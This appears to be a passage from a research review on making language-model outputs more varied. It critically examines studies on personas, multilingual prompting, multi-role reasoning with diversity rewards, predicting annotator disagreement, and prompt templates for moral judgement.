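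Even when totals are similar, the values behind them can differ. When people disagreed with a social norm, they most often cited personal growth, whereas the models favoured freedom and autonomy. By one measure, GPT-4's criteria matched people's 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. These figures may overstate the match, because GPT-4 had also extracted the criteria from what people wrote. A check found that over 99% of the model's opinions fitted their stated stance, but this doesn't show that anyone holds those opinions. Hayati and colleagues did not compare the opinions with survey data, and their workers were mostly white, with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification.

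*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) reuses the method in a system that turns Reddit discussions into news articles covering several viewpoints. GPT-4o wrote six opinions per statement, with criteria but no worked example. The diversity scores were 0.466 on social norms and 0.478 on debate claims, well above the 0.355 and 0.376 in the table for the same model. But this is only a loose replication. Ghosh and colleagues copied the older scores instead of rerunning the older prompt, and those scores come from lists of about ten opinions, where later entries have more chance of repeating earlier ones. The study also had no free-form condition, so its results don't show whether naming criteria helps.

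Their comparison with and without retrieval is more informative. They gave the model documents related to the statement, hoping to make the opinions more varied and better grounded. The diversity scores instead fell slightly, to 0.441 and 0.448, perhaps because all the opinions drew on the same documents. The opinions may still have become more specific or better supported, but Ghosh and colleagues measured only their diversity. They left retrieval out of the public version.

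### Personas and revision in product ideas

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, make the comparison that is missing from the work on opinions. They ran 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o, each of which produced ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. In one condition, every session used the same prompt. In another, every session used a different "ordinary" persona, such as a retired politician or a student who enjoys Zumba, drawn at random from a public collection. In a third, the personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs. Each persona had its own session, whereas some methods put several roles into one response. They also collected ten ideas from each of 99 people.

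They avoided embeddings as their main measure because these reflect wording too much. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, while two people's ideas about eating more fruit had only 0.37. Instead, they had a model label each idea with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, which gives 28 categories and 810 possible combinations.

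The labels make it possible to separate two causes of repetition. Different sessions may begin with the same idea, and a session may then stay close to its own early ideas. Psychologists call the second cause fixation. Deng and colleagues measure it by the average number of new categories that each further idea adds, at most three. A lower number means more fixation. The table gives this average and the number of different combinations among the roughly 990 ideas per condition, for GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

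| Condition | New categories per idea, GPT-4o | Combinations, GPT-4o | New categories per idea, GPT-5.6 Sol | Combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 1.023 | 89 | 0.992 | 68 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 0.985 | 164 | 0.815 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 0.875 | 208 | 0.816 | 198 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 1.354 | 162 | 1.410 | 144 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt with ordinary personas | 1.067 | 264 | 1.215 | 263 |
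| People, for comparison | 1.020 | 208 | 1.020 | 208 |

Prompting GPT-4o with ordinary personas more than doubled the number of combinations it produced from the same number of ideas and calls. This is strong evidence that using different prompts can give more varied content than sampling repeatedly from one prompt. In a separate run, making the output more random by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 added only eight combinations, and at 2.0 the text was often incoherent.

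Personas made the starting points more varied across sessions but the ideas within each session less varied. With ordinary personas, the rate of new categories fell from 1.023 to 0.875, probably because the persona stays in the model's context and influences every idea. An entrepreneur persona had no significant effect on the rate for GPT-4o, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it lowered the rate as much as an ordinary persona did.

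The chain-of-thought prompt appears to solve this problem. It tells the model to draft ten short titles, make them bolder and more different from each other, and then describe each idea in a sentence. The rate rose from 1.023 to 1.354 without personas and from 0.875 to 1.067 with them.

Reasoning probably did not cause this gain. The prompt also tells the model to return only the ten finished ideas. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning stage, so if it followed that instruction, it never wrote down the titles or revised them. The gain may instead come from the request for different ideas, or from having the model write all ten in one response rather than one at a time.

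In a further test, GPT-4o revised the one-at-a-time ideas to make them bolder and more distinct. The rate rose only from 1.023 to 1.105, a quarter of the earlier gain. With ordinary personas, it rose from 0.875 to 0.930, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). The model did have a written draft to improve, but finished ideas may be harder to move away from than short titles. People who drafted and revised in a similar way didn't improve significantly either.

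The need for different starting points may be growing. In groups of ten sessions with the same prompt, the first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. The minimum is three, because even ten identical ideas have a goal, a need and a form. GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions began with very similar ideas even though it is a reasoning model, used here at its low reasoning setting. Prompting it with ordinary personas raised its average to 13.1.

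Deng and colleagues did not rate the ideas, so an impractical product counts as much as a good one. A company could still benefit from a wider pool if it can recognise the best ideas in it. The totals also don't show how many of people's ideas the model also produces. GPT-4o with ordinary personas and the human participants each produced 208 combinations, but the two sets may differ.

### Built-in reasoning and the sameness of stories

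Reasoning without any instruction to vary the result has at most a small effect on stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers on 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, using two stories per writer for each prompt. A judge reads a reference story and two others, and decides which of the two is more similar to it in themes, events and outcome. A writer's self-similarity is how often, when the reference story is theirs, the judge picks their other story over another writer's. It would be about 50% if a writer's stories were no more similar to each other than to other writers' stories.

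Almost all the larger models had a self-similarity between 80% and 90%, compared with 31% for the human writers. So a story by one person usually resembled a model's story more than another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models write something close to an average human story but lack the range of human writers. A single answer can therefore be typical of what people write even if a hundred such answers together represent people badly.

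Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 raised its self-similarity from 83.5% to 89.8%. The other test compared separately trained reasoning and non-reasoning versions of OLMo 3.1, but the direction of its result is unclear. The paper describes the reasoning version as less self-similar but gives the figures as "93.5 vs 89.8", which would mean the opposite if the reasoning figure comes first, as it does for Qwen3. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that any effect is mild and depends on the model family.

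Differences of four to six points are weak evidence in either direction, because the judge in this test was a small model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. A model's self-similarity score can also rise without its stories becoming more alike, if reasoning moves them all away from the other models' stories.

Asking for variety did less for stories than for product ideas. In another test, each model received all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and had to write one as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones. The standard may be higher for stories, since a product idea counts as new if it falls into a different category, whereas a story needs a different theme, plot or ending. The study didn't test personas, which worked best for the first product ideas.

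It also didn't rate the quality of the stories, so it can't show whether the more varied ones were better. The human stories had an advantage in quality because each had at least 100 upvotes from forum users, while the models' stories weren't selected this way.

### Changing the language

Prompting in different languages, like assigning different personas, gives each run a different starting point. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese, then translate the answers back and combine them. Each prompt also contains a cultural cue, such as telling the model that it speaks Chinese. A fuller version adds a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

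They tested this on social norms with which 25% to 75% of human annotators had agreed. The model chose from four answers, two agreeing and two disagreeing, each with its own reason. They measured the entropy of the chosen reasons over three runs, scaled from 0 (the same choice every time) to 1 (the maximum spread). With GPT-4o, three English rewordings of the prompt scored 0.079. The same prompts scored 0.161 at a higher temperature, and three personas without cultural details scored 0.166. The full cultural cues scored 0.280 in English and 0.300 with translation.

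So on GPT-4o, the cues account for nearly all of the gain. In preliminary tests, translation without a cue did not raise diversity. But with the smaller GPT-4o mini, translating the full prompts raised the score from 0.167 to 0.304, so translation can help substantially when the prompt includes a cue.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the extra variety was real. They had models name people in various professions, such as singers, and asked human annotators to look up a sample of the Chinese names. With the simple cue, 73% of the names from English prompts belonged to a real person in that profession, compared with 88% from Chinese prompts, so without this check the English prompts would have looked better than they were. The fuller cues raised the figures to 81% for English and 92% for Chinese.

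Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, change only the language a model reasons in, keeping the question and final answer in English. They begin the model's reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", which usually keeps the rest of the reasoning in that language, and then begin the answer with an English sentence.

A classifier grouped equivalent answers among 15 responses to each of 100 open-ended questions. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, its 15 answers fell into about 4.3 groups. Reasoning in a single other language gave 5.4 groups on average, and Hebrew gave the most, at 6.2. Using 15 languages once each gave 6.6. The other three models' answers also became more varied, and for all four models about half the improvement came from switching from English to an average other language and the rest from mixing languages.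 The best single language beat the mixture in three of eight comparisons, but nobody would know beforehand which language to choose.

With Qwen3-8B, mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as using English at 2.0. This would be an advantage if the text is more coherent at 1.0, as it was for GPT-4o in the product study, but Xu and Zhang don't report quality at these two settings.

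GPT-4o mini rated answers generated at the usual temperature of 0.6, and reasoning in another language lowered the average score by 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100. With the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, quality fell from 95.8 to 89.2 in Hebrew, and the four languages with the lowest quality were all among the five with the greatest variety. Some of that model's new answers may therefore be new only because the reasoning went wrong. Qwen3-8B lost little quality in Hebrew, so faulty reasoning can't explain all of the added variety.

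Xu and Zhang also used multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the entropy of Qwen3-8B's answers was 40.0 with English reasoning and 59.0 with mixed languages. Telling the model to give novel responses resulted in 52.7. On the larger Qwen3-32B, this instruction led to higher entropy than mixed languages did (53.4 versus 50.4).

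Higher entropy doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to human views. Suppose 80% of people choose one of two answers and 20% choose the other. A model that splits its answers evenly has higher entropy than one that splits them 80 to 20, but it represents those people less well. Both language studies measured only how widely the models' answers were spread. They could also have compared that spread with people's views, because the survey records how people answered and the social-norms dataset records how many annotators agreed with each statement.

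## Several roles inside one chain of reasoning

In the product study by Deng and colleagues, each persona had a separate session, so personas could not respond to one another. When a model instead adopts several roles in turn within one chain of reasoning, a later role can object to an earlier one or just copy it. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason this way with a method they call MultiRole-R1. (They are not the group behind self-consistency or multilingual prompting.) Some of their test questions have a separate correct answer for each country, so the models' answers can be compared with real opinions, which the language studies did not do.

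### Building the training examples

The training questions come from three multiple-choice datasets. BBQ contains questions about members of different social groups, often without enough information to answer them. In one item, a server and a professor both had their bags searched at an airport, and the question is who was free of drugs; the right answer is that nobody can tell. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions with answers from different countries. ETHICS includes questions such as whether most people would find a test proctor's remark reasonable.

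The method has five steps:

1. The model proposes roles that might disagree about a question. For a question about where a dentist's injured patients came from, the sample roles are an emergency room doctor, a police officer and an accident analyst. The selection favours roles that are relevant to the question and different from each other.
2. The model answers several times in each role, at a temperature of 1. Only the reasoning that leads to the role's most frequent answer stays in the dataset.
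3. The reasoning from three roles goes into one chain, in random order.
4. The model trains on 2,700 of these chains.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each question and learns to favour the ones with above-average rewards. Accuracy makes up 90% of the reward and a diversity score the other 10%.

Step 2 applies self-consistency to each role separately, so it removes variation within a role but keeps disagreements between roles. It also doesn't require knowing the correct answers. When Wang and colleagues filtered with correct answers instead, accuracy after step 4 was higher in 18 of 24 combinations of model and task, but always by less than three points.

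At test time, each role's answer is scored separately on GlobalOpinionQA and on CALI, a test of inferences that depend on culture. If the model answers for Brazil, Britain and the Czech Republic and matches two of them, it scores two thirds. On the other tasks, the final answer is chosen by a vote among the roles' answers, as in self-consistency, except that the model has the other roles' reasoning in its context.

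### How many roles are enough?

In a pilot for *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to think from the viewpoints of one to six roles and counted the distinct opinions in its answers. The count rose with the number of roles and then levelled off. An early version of the paper puts the plateau at four roles, while the conference slides (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) put the turning point at three, the number MultiRole-R1 uses.

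The plateau may have more to do with the questions than with the roles. In their later analysis, Wang and colleagues count each answer option as one opinion. If the pilot counted opinions the same way, a sixth role could not add a third opinion to a yes-or-no question, although it might still add a new reason.

The same count shows how often the roles disagree after training. The untrained model gave one opinion per question. After fine-tuning on the three-role chains (step 4), it gave an average of 1.91 on GlobalOpinionQA, 1.38 on ETHICS and 1.41 on BBQ. The full method raised these to 2.07, 1.41 and 1.44. An average of 1.41 on yes-or-no questions means the roles disagreed on 41% of them. So on most ETHICS and BBQ questions, three roles chosen for their potential to conflict all gave the same answer. On BBQ that is often desirable, because there is only one right answer.

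### Prompting compared with training

Without fine-tuning, role prompts had mixed effects. Compared with plain chain-of-thought prompting, a role-play prompt raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy on BBQ from 62.5% to 73.6% but lowered it on CommonsenseQA from 63.1% to 55.1%. After fine-tuning on the three-role chains, the same model scored 85.6% on BBQ and 66.9% on CommonsenseQA.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B, the newest of the four models in the study. "Longer reasoning" is a baseline without training, in which the program inserts the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to end its reasoning, extending it to up to about three times the usual length. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

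| Setting | BBQ | GlobalOpinionQA | ETHICS | CALI | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 91.7 | 42.1 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 80.8 | 85.4 |
| Role-play prompt | 89.8 | 47.6 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 93.6 |
| Longer reasoning | 95.2 | 43.4 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| Fine-tuning on three-role chains | 94.1 | 50.3 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 91.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning for accuracy | 95.9 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 92.0 |
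| The same with the diversity bonus | 97.0 | 51.7 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 95.0 |

The role-play prompt lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. Fine-tuning did better, but it beat longer reasoning by only 1.4 points on average, and by only about a quarter of a point on the five tasks other than GlobalOpinionQA. GlobalOpinionQA is the training task where the correct answer depends on who is answering, so it makes sense that roles would help most there.

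Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6 points over plain chain-of-thought prompting across all models and tasks. They credit 7.5 points to the variety of perspectives in fine-tuning and 3.1 to reinforcement learning with the bonus, although their slides give 8.3 and 6.6. Both the 7.5 and the 8.3 also include the effects of additional training and longer answers. Separating these effects would require a control model trained on three chains of the same length that all come from one role. Neither the study nor the poster experiments had such a control.

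Work on prompting has a similar gap. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) had small models examine each question from three fixed perspectives. This beat direct answering in 19 of 27 combinations of model and task, but it also took many more model calls.

### A diversity score with eight parts

The diversity score in MultiRole-R1 is meant to be the plain average of eight measures, each calculated on a single response:

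| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Lexical | Variety of words (distinct-1) |
| Entropy | How evenly the text uses its vocabulary |
| Sentence length | Standard deviation of sentence length divided by the mean |
| Sentence pattern | How evenly the text mixes statements, questions and other types |
| Adjacent sentences | Average share of words that neighbouring sentences don't have in common |
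| Yule's K | How little the text relies on a few frequent words, after rescaling so that higher means more varied |
| Bigrams | Variety of word pairs (distinct-2) |
| Function words | How evenly the text uses words like "the" and "of" |

None of these measures compares one role with another, and like other word-based scores, they can't distinguish a new reason from a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues first tried the average embedding distance between the passages written in different roles. They dropped it because it was too sensitive to wording, but the measures they chose instead measure almost only wording.

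The published score is also adjusted for length. With the 7B model and a plain chain-of-thought prompt, answers to ETHICS questions averaged 45 words, and the adjustment lowers their score from 49.4 to 36.1. After fine-tuning, the answers averaged 1,288 words, and the adjustment raises their score from 71.8 to 82.2. Some correction for length is reasonable, but this one changes the conclusions. The fine-tuned 7B model scores below the longer-reasoning baseline on all six tasks before the adjustment, but above it on three afterward. Yet fine-tuning taught the model to use several roles and raised the number of opinions, so the unadjusted score seems to miss the most important change.

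The published scores also contain an error somewhere. On BBQ, the 7B model's score before adjustment rose 4.2 points, from 72.2 after fine-tuning to 76.4 after reinforcement learning for accuracy. But none of the eight parts rose by more than 2.2 points, and an average cannot rise by more than its fastest-rising part. The plain average of the parts is 74.2 at both stages. The two published scores therefore can't come from the same formula, and the difference favours reinforcement learning.

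### Does the score predict accuracy?

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy has an average correlation of 0.74 with diversity and 0.55 with response length. They conclude that diversity, not longer answers, drives the improvement. The averages cover 24 combinations of model and task, and diversity has the stronger correlation in 18 of them.

Each of these correlations is based on a handful of prompting and training methods, which differ in much more than diversity. On ETHICS, for example, the 7B model wrote answers of about 45 words with three of the prompting methods, and their diversity scores were 36 to 38. With the other four methods in the published breakdown, it wrote over 400 words and the scores were 82 to 87. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.89 with diversity and 0.90 with length, and both correlations mostly reflect the gap between these two groups.

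The correlations also seem to leave out direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't fit the pattern. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and Wang and colleagues tested it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. The accuracy and diversity results for the 7B model reproduce the published correlations only without the DPO run. Including it lowers the correlation on BBQ from 0.94 to about 0.70, and the average over the six tasks from about 0.80 to 0.62. The published average correlation for length on this model is also 0.62, but that figure can't include DPO because the paper doesn't give the length of the DPO answers.

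Methods that change diversity directly provide a better test. Adding the diversity bonus to reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's diversity score on all six tasks, while accuracy rose on four and fell on two. DPO lowered the diversity score on all six tasks relative to fine-tuning alone, and accuracy still rose on five.

The bonus did better on the other models, raising accuracy on all six tasks for each of them. The average gain was 1.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 1.6 on the 14B Qwen model. Most of these gains are small for test sets of 500 to 1,000 questions, but accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, which is unlikely to be chance alone unless a few lucky training runs produced the whole pattern.

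The bonus probably helps a little, but the DPO results show that accuracy doesn't depend closely on the diversity score. On ETHICS, DPO cut the 14B model's diversity score from 71.3 to 42.3, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 81.5% to 81.9%.

### When the reward is also the result

A model rewarded for a high diversity score should end up with a higher one. The increase therefore shows that the training worked, but it does not show that the model considers more perspectives.

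The bonus can also have more influence than its 10% weight suggests. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four correct answers with diversity scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.88. Their rewards are 0.980, 0.982, 0.986 and 0.988, which become −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Small differences in wording then determine the whole update. If the last two answers are wrong instead, the correct answers get values close to 1 and the wrong ones close to −1, so diversity hardly matters.

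Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from a group of equally accurate answers. But on questions the model always gets right, it then learns only to vary its wording. That probably applies to much of BBQ, where the stronger models were already about 96% accurate without the bonus.

On every task, the 7B model's largest gain from the bonus was in Yule's K or distinct word pairs, the two parts of the score most sensitive to repetition. Repetition was a problem after fine-tuning. The Llama model's answers to CommonsenseQA averaged 4,477 words, and fewer than half of their word pairs were distinct. Averaged over models and tasks, answers shrank from 1,573 words after fine-tuning to 850 after reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, and to 658 when the bonus was added. The bonus may therefore improve accuracy partly by making models repeat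 themselves less, which is useful but has little to do with roles.

To validate the score, three PhD-level raters judged the diversity of 240 outputs, and Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.88 to 0.95 between the ratings and the score. For the 7B and Llama models, these figures match the correlation between the average rating and average score on each of six tasks, all for the fully trained model. They show that tasks with higher scores also tend to get higher diversity ratings, but not that raters would find a model's answers more varied after training with the bonus than without it.

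Two other results depend less on the score. On GlobalOpinionQA, the bonus raised the number of distinct opinions to 2.07, from 1.73 with reinforcement learning for accuracy alone. The increases on ETHICS and BBQ were smaller. The bonus also raised the chance that at least one of five attempts at a GlobalOpinionQA question was correct, whereas this chance fell during training without the bonus. Both results suggest that the bonus affects more than wording. But five random guesses at a two-option question would include the right answer 97% of the time, so the second result could mean the answers were more scattered rather than better informed.

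The evidence for a wider benefit is weaker. The models trained only on subjective questions, yet they scored on average 5.8 points higher on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, than with plain chain-of-thought prompting. Longer reasoning without training gave 2.8 of those points, and reinforcement learning without the bonus gave 5.1, so the bonus added only 0.7 points, less than a quarter of one problem.

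### Several chains without roles

In *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*, Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024) introduced Diverse Chains of Thought, an earlier method than MultiRole-R1. They trained models to write up to four chains of thought in one response and then give a final answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the training chains in response to different prompts, such as "Let's think step by step", and they kept only chains with correct answers. As a control, which MultiRole-R1 lacks, they trained baseline models on the same chains, but as separate examples with one chain each.

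The training chains were the same, so any difference must come from how the model learns to combine them. Writing several chains raised the average score by 1.8 to 2.2 points on four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Puerto and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose the number of chains for each dataset, which gave their method a small advantage over the baseline.

Almost all of the benefit came from the second chain. It raised the score on the validation questions by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while a third and fourth chain added no consistent gain. This resembles the plateau in the MultiRole-R1 pilot, but the measure here is accuracy, so the number of answer options can't explain this plateau as easily.

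The training doesn't guarantee that the chains differ, and Puerto and colleagues note that a model need not change its reasoning if the first chain is correct. They read 31 cases in which asking for a second chain turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 21 of these, the first chain was the same as when the model wrote only one. The second chain took a different line of reasoning in 15 of the 21, and in most of the others it corrected a step or the conclusion. A new line of reasoning can correct a wrong answer, but because the sample includes only successes, it doesn't show how often that happens or how often a second chain makes a right answer wrong.

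The additional chains also use more tokens. When the baseline models took a vote over four samples, they beat a single response with several chains on both Llama models but lost to it on both of the smaller Phi models. Putting the chains in one response is therefore not reliably better than sampling them separately. Two of the four models also got worse on yes-or-no questions. Puerto and colleagues suggest that a second chain has less to revise when there are only two possible answers, which would apply equally to ETHICS.

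Newer reasoning models may need less help to consider alternatives. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared such models with similar models that had no reasoning training, on 8,262 problems, without assigning any roles. After controlling for length, they found that a judge model identified shifts of perspective more often in the reasoning models' chains, by 21 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for QwQ-32B. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five perspectives, including a sceptic who rechecks assumptions.

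Kim and colleagues also trained small models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting, and these models began to question themselves and change perspective more often. Models first trained on reasoning written as a conversation improved faster than models first trained on a monologue, especially early on. This comparison is closer to the control that MultiRole-R1 lacked, because both groups received preliminary training and only the form of the reasoning differed. It suggests that an exchange between perspectives can help a model learn, although a faster start doesn't necessarily lead to a better final model.

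The judge's count of perspectives is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of real debates with the names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. But those debates had several speakers. When a single model writes "Wait, that's not a word", the judge may count a second perspective even though the model has only corrected a mistake.

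## Sarcasm, moral dilemmas and automated scoring

People often disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic or who is to blame for a quarrel, and even trained markers differ over whether a student has understood something. Extra explanations may not improve such judgements. They may all lead to the same answer, which leaves nothing to combine, or they may lead to different answers with no way to pick out the good ones. The extra reasoning may also be poor and make the answers worse. More varied prompts might help when the answers are too similar, but they don't solve the other two problems.

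### Predicting how raters will disagree

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third in a series of competitions on learning from disagreement. The datasets keep every rater's label instead of one majority label. Raters scored replies from 1 to 6 for sarcasm, marked replies as ironic or not, scored from −5 to 5 how closely two questions paraphrase each other, and decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A system has to predict either the distribution of an item's ratings or the label each rater gave.

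Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, entered with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and ran it ten times per item with the same prompt. They tested two ways of getting a final prediction from the ten runs. The simple way is to average the distributions, or to take a vote on each rater's label. The other is best-of-n, in which a judge model marks every step of the reasoning as great, okay or bad. A great step counts as one point and any other as zero, and the method keeps the prediction with the highest average.

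For sarcasm and paraphrase, the error measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. If half the raters give a reply a 1 and half give it a 3, a prediction that everyone gives it a 2 has a distance of 1, because every rating has to move by one point. Irony and inference use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Lower is better for both. The last row of the table shows the result if someone who knew the raters' answers had picked the best of the ten predictions.

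| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Best of ten, according to the judge | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best of ten, knowing the answers | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The judge's choice was no better than a single prediction, although the ten predictions usually included a much better one. So best-of-n failed because the judge chose poorly, not because the predictions were too alike. The last row exaggerates what a good judge could achieve, because most items have only a handful of raters. Their ratings are therefore partly due to chance, and one of ten predictions will often match them by luck.

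For both measures, the distance of an average distribution is never greater than the average distance of its parts, so only the size of the improvement is informative. If one prediction puts all the ratings at 1 and another puts them all at 3, each has a distance of 1 from the divided raters in the example, but their average matches the raters exactly. If both predictions put all the ratings at 2, averaging changes nothing. Ruiz and colleagues also found that averaging helped more when the predictions differed more. It achieved 3–11% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the answers where the ten predictions differed least, and 17–46% where they differed most.

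The judge may have had too little information. In one item, Steve wants to quit his job and travel with a girl he met the night before while drunk, and a friend bluntly tells him not to. One of the model's answers contains only steps that would suit any item, such as analysing the reply for elements of sarcasm. Another includes the specific point that the friend criticises Steve directly, without mock praise. The model's longer private reasoning was specific in both cases, so the first answer became vague when the model wrote up its steps for the judge.

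To check that the method itself worked, Ruiz and colleagues tested it on mathematics, where it raised the rate of correct answers by 14% on one dataset and 18% on another. They excluded problems that the model solved in all ten attempts, which makes these gains look larger, but the judge could clearly distinguish good mathematical reasoning from bad.

Voting on individual raters' labels slightly reduced errors on three of the four datasets. But on sarcasm and irony, predicting each rater's most frequent label worked better. For irony, its error rate was 30%, compared with 40% for the vote, so the model made little use of the information it had about the raters.

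#### Removing the instruction about perspectives

The prompt included the sentence "Think about the perspectives that different annotators might have", followed by a request to consider how the annotators might interpret the text. Ruiz and colleagues removed this instruction and measured the distances again. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the average distance.

| Dataset | With the instruction | Without it |
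|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.002–1.013 | 1.027–1.040 |
| Irony | 0.256–0.258 | 0.263–0.265 |
| Inference | 0.217–0.227 | 0.236–0.247 |
| Paraphrase | 1.838–1.920 | 1.840–1.924 |

Without the instruction, the distance rose by about 3% on sarcasm and irony and about 9% on inference, and the intervals don't overlap. The instruction made no difference on paraphrase. The intervals may understate the uncertainty, since the main results give a distance of 1.96 for a single paraphrase prediction, which lies outside the interval for the same prompt.

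The benefit is real but no larger than that of other small changes to the prompt. Removing a dictionary definition of sarcasm raised the distance by about 6%, while removing a definition of irony lowered it by about 4%. The experiment provides little evidence about using several prompts, because the instruction is to give all the perspectives in one response. Ruiz and colleagues also did not measure whether the instruction made the rationales more varied.

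Using a reasoning model may itself have hurt the results. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Plain chain-of-thought prompting helped ordinary chat models predict disagreement, but reasoning learned from rewards for verifiably correct answers made the predictions worse. Such training may teach a model to settle on one answer even when the task requires it to consider several.

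### Ten templates for moral judgement

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompt, testing ten templates on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each model answered once per template, at temperature 0, and the study didn't combine the answers.

One set of questions came from ETHICS, also used for MultiRole-R1, and asked whether a short scenario was acceptable. The other came from Scruples, a collection of longer dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For these dilemmas, the model had to blame the post's author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or say that it needed more information.

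The simplest template requests only a verdict, and a variant adds an instruction to think step by step. Two others include solved examples, one with rationales of one to three sentences and one without. In the role template, the model answers as a reasonable adult or an ethics professor. In "Two value systems", the model examines the case using a list of basic human values, then using an ethics of care, and combines the two in the same response. "Plan, then solve" has two stages. In self-correction, the model criticises and revises its answer up to three times. The thought experiment has five stages, in which the model generates what-if questions, answers them, writes three summaries, picks one and decides.

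The models also stated how confident they were. The calibration error is the average gap between that confidence and the models' accuracy. If a model is 90% sure of a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap is 20 points. The table shows averages across the four models.

| Template | ETHICS accuracy (%) | ETHICS calibration error (points) | Scruples accuracy (%) | Tokens per Scruples dilemma |
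|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 92.2 | 7.3 | 47.3 | 660 |
| Step by step | 91.5 | 9.8 | 46.8 | 710 |
| Examples | 93.1 | 6.6 | 54.2 | 960 |
| Examples with short rationales | 92.7 | 7.4 | 58.9 | 940 |
| Role | 91.8 | 5.1 | 55.7 | 860 |
| First principles | 90.3 | 9.9 | 54.6 | 1,530 |
| Plan, then solve | 92.3 | 6.1 | 52.4 | 1,540 |
| Two value systems | 88.3 | 11.2 | 52.7 | 1,970 |
| Self-correction | 78.8 | 11.1 | 41.7 | 5,950 |
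| Thought experiment | 82.3 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 16,730 |

The two templates that used the most tokens did worst on the long dilemmas in Scruples. The thought experiment had the lowest accuracy with every model, tied with self-correction on Claude, and used about 18 times as many tokens as examples with short rationales. A vote among roughly 18 of those shorter answers would have used about the same number of tokens.

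Thomas and colleagues tested the expensive templates on fewer cases, sometimes only 50, but the difference remained highly significant when they compared templates on the same cases. Answer format may explain part of the difference. With the thought experiment, Gemini scored 15.4% on Scruples, less than the 20% it would get by guessing among five labels. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, the program that extracts the verdicts can misread long answers, so some correct judgements may have counted as wrong.

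Poor reasoning probably explains much of the rest. With the self-correction template, the model has to find mistakes in its previous answer even if there are none, which can lead it to abandon correct verdicts. Thomas and colleagues changed "put shampoo in her coffee" to "put sugar in her coffee", and the model judged the harmless version correctly with the role template but not with self-correction. More stages helped with a different task. GPT-4.1 complied with 15.6% of disguised harmful requests under the thought experiment, compared with 48.7% with only a basic instruction. Looking for possible harm is useful there, but it could distort a judgement about an everyday quarrel.

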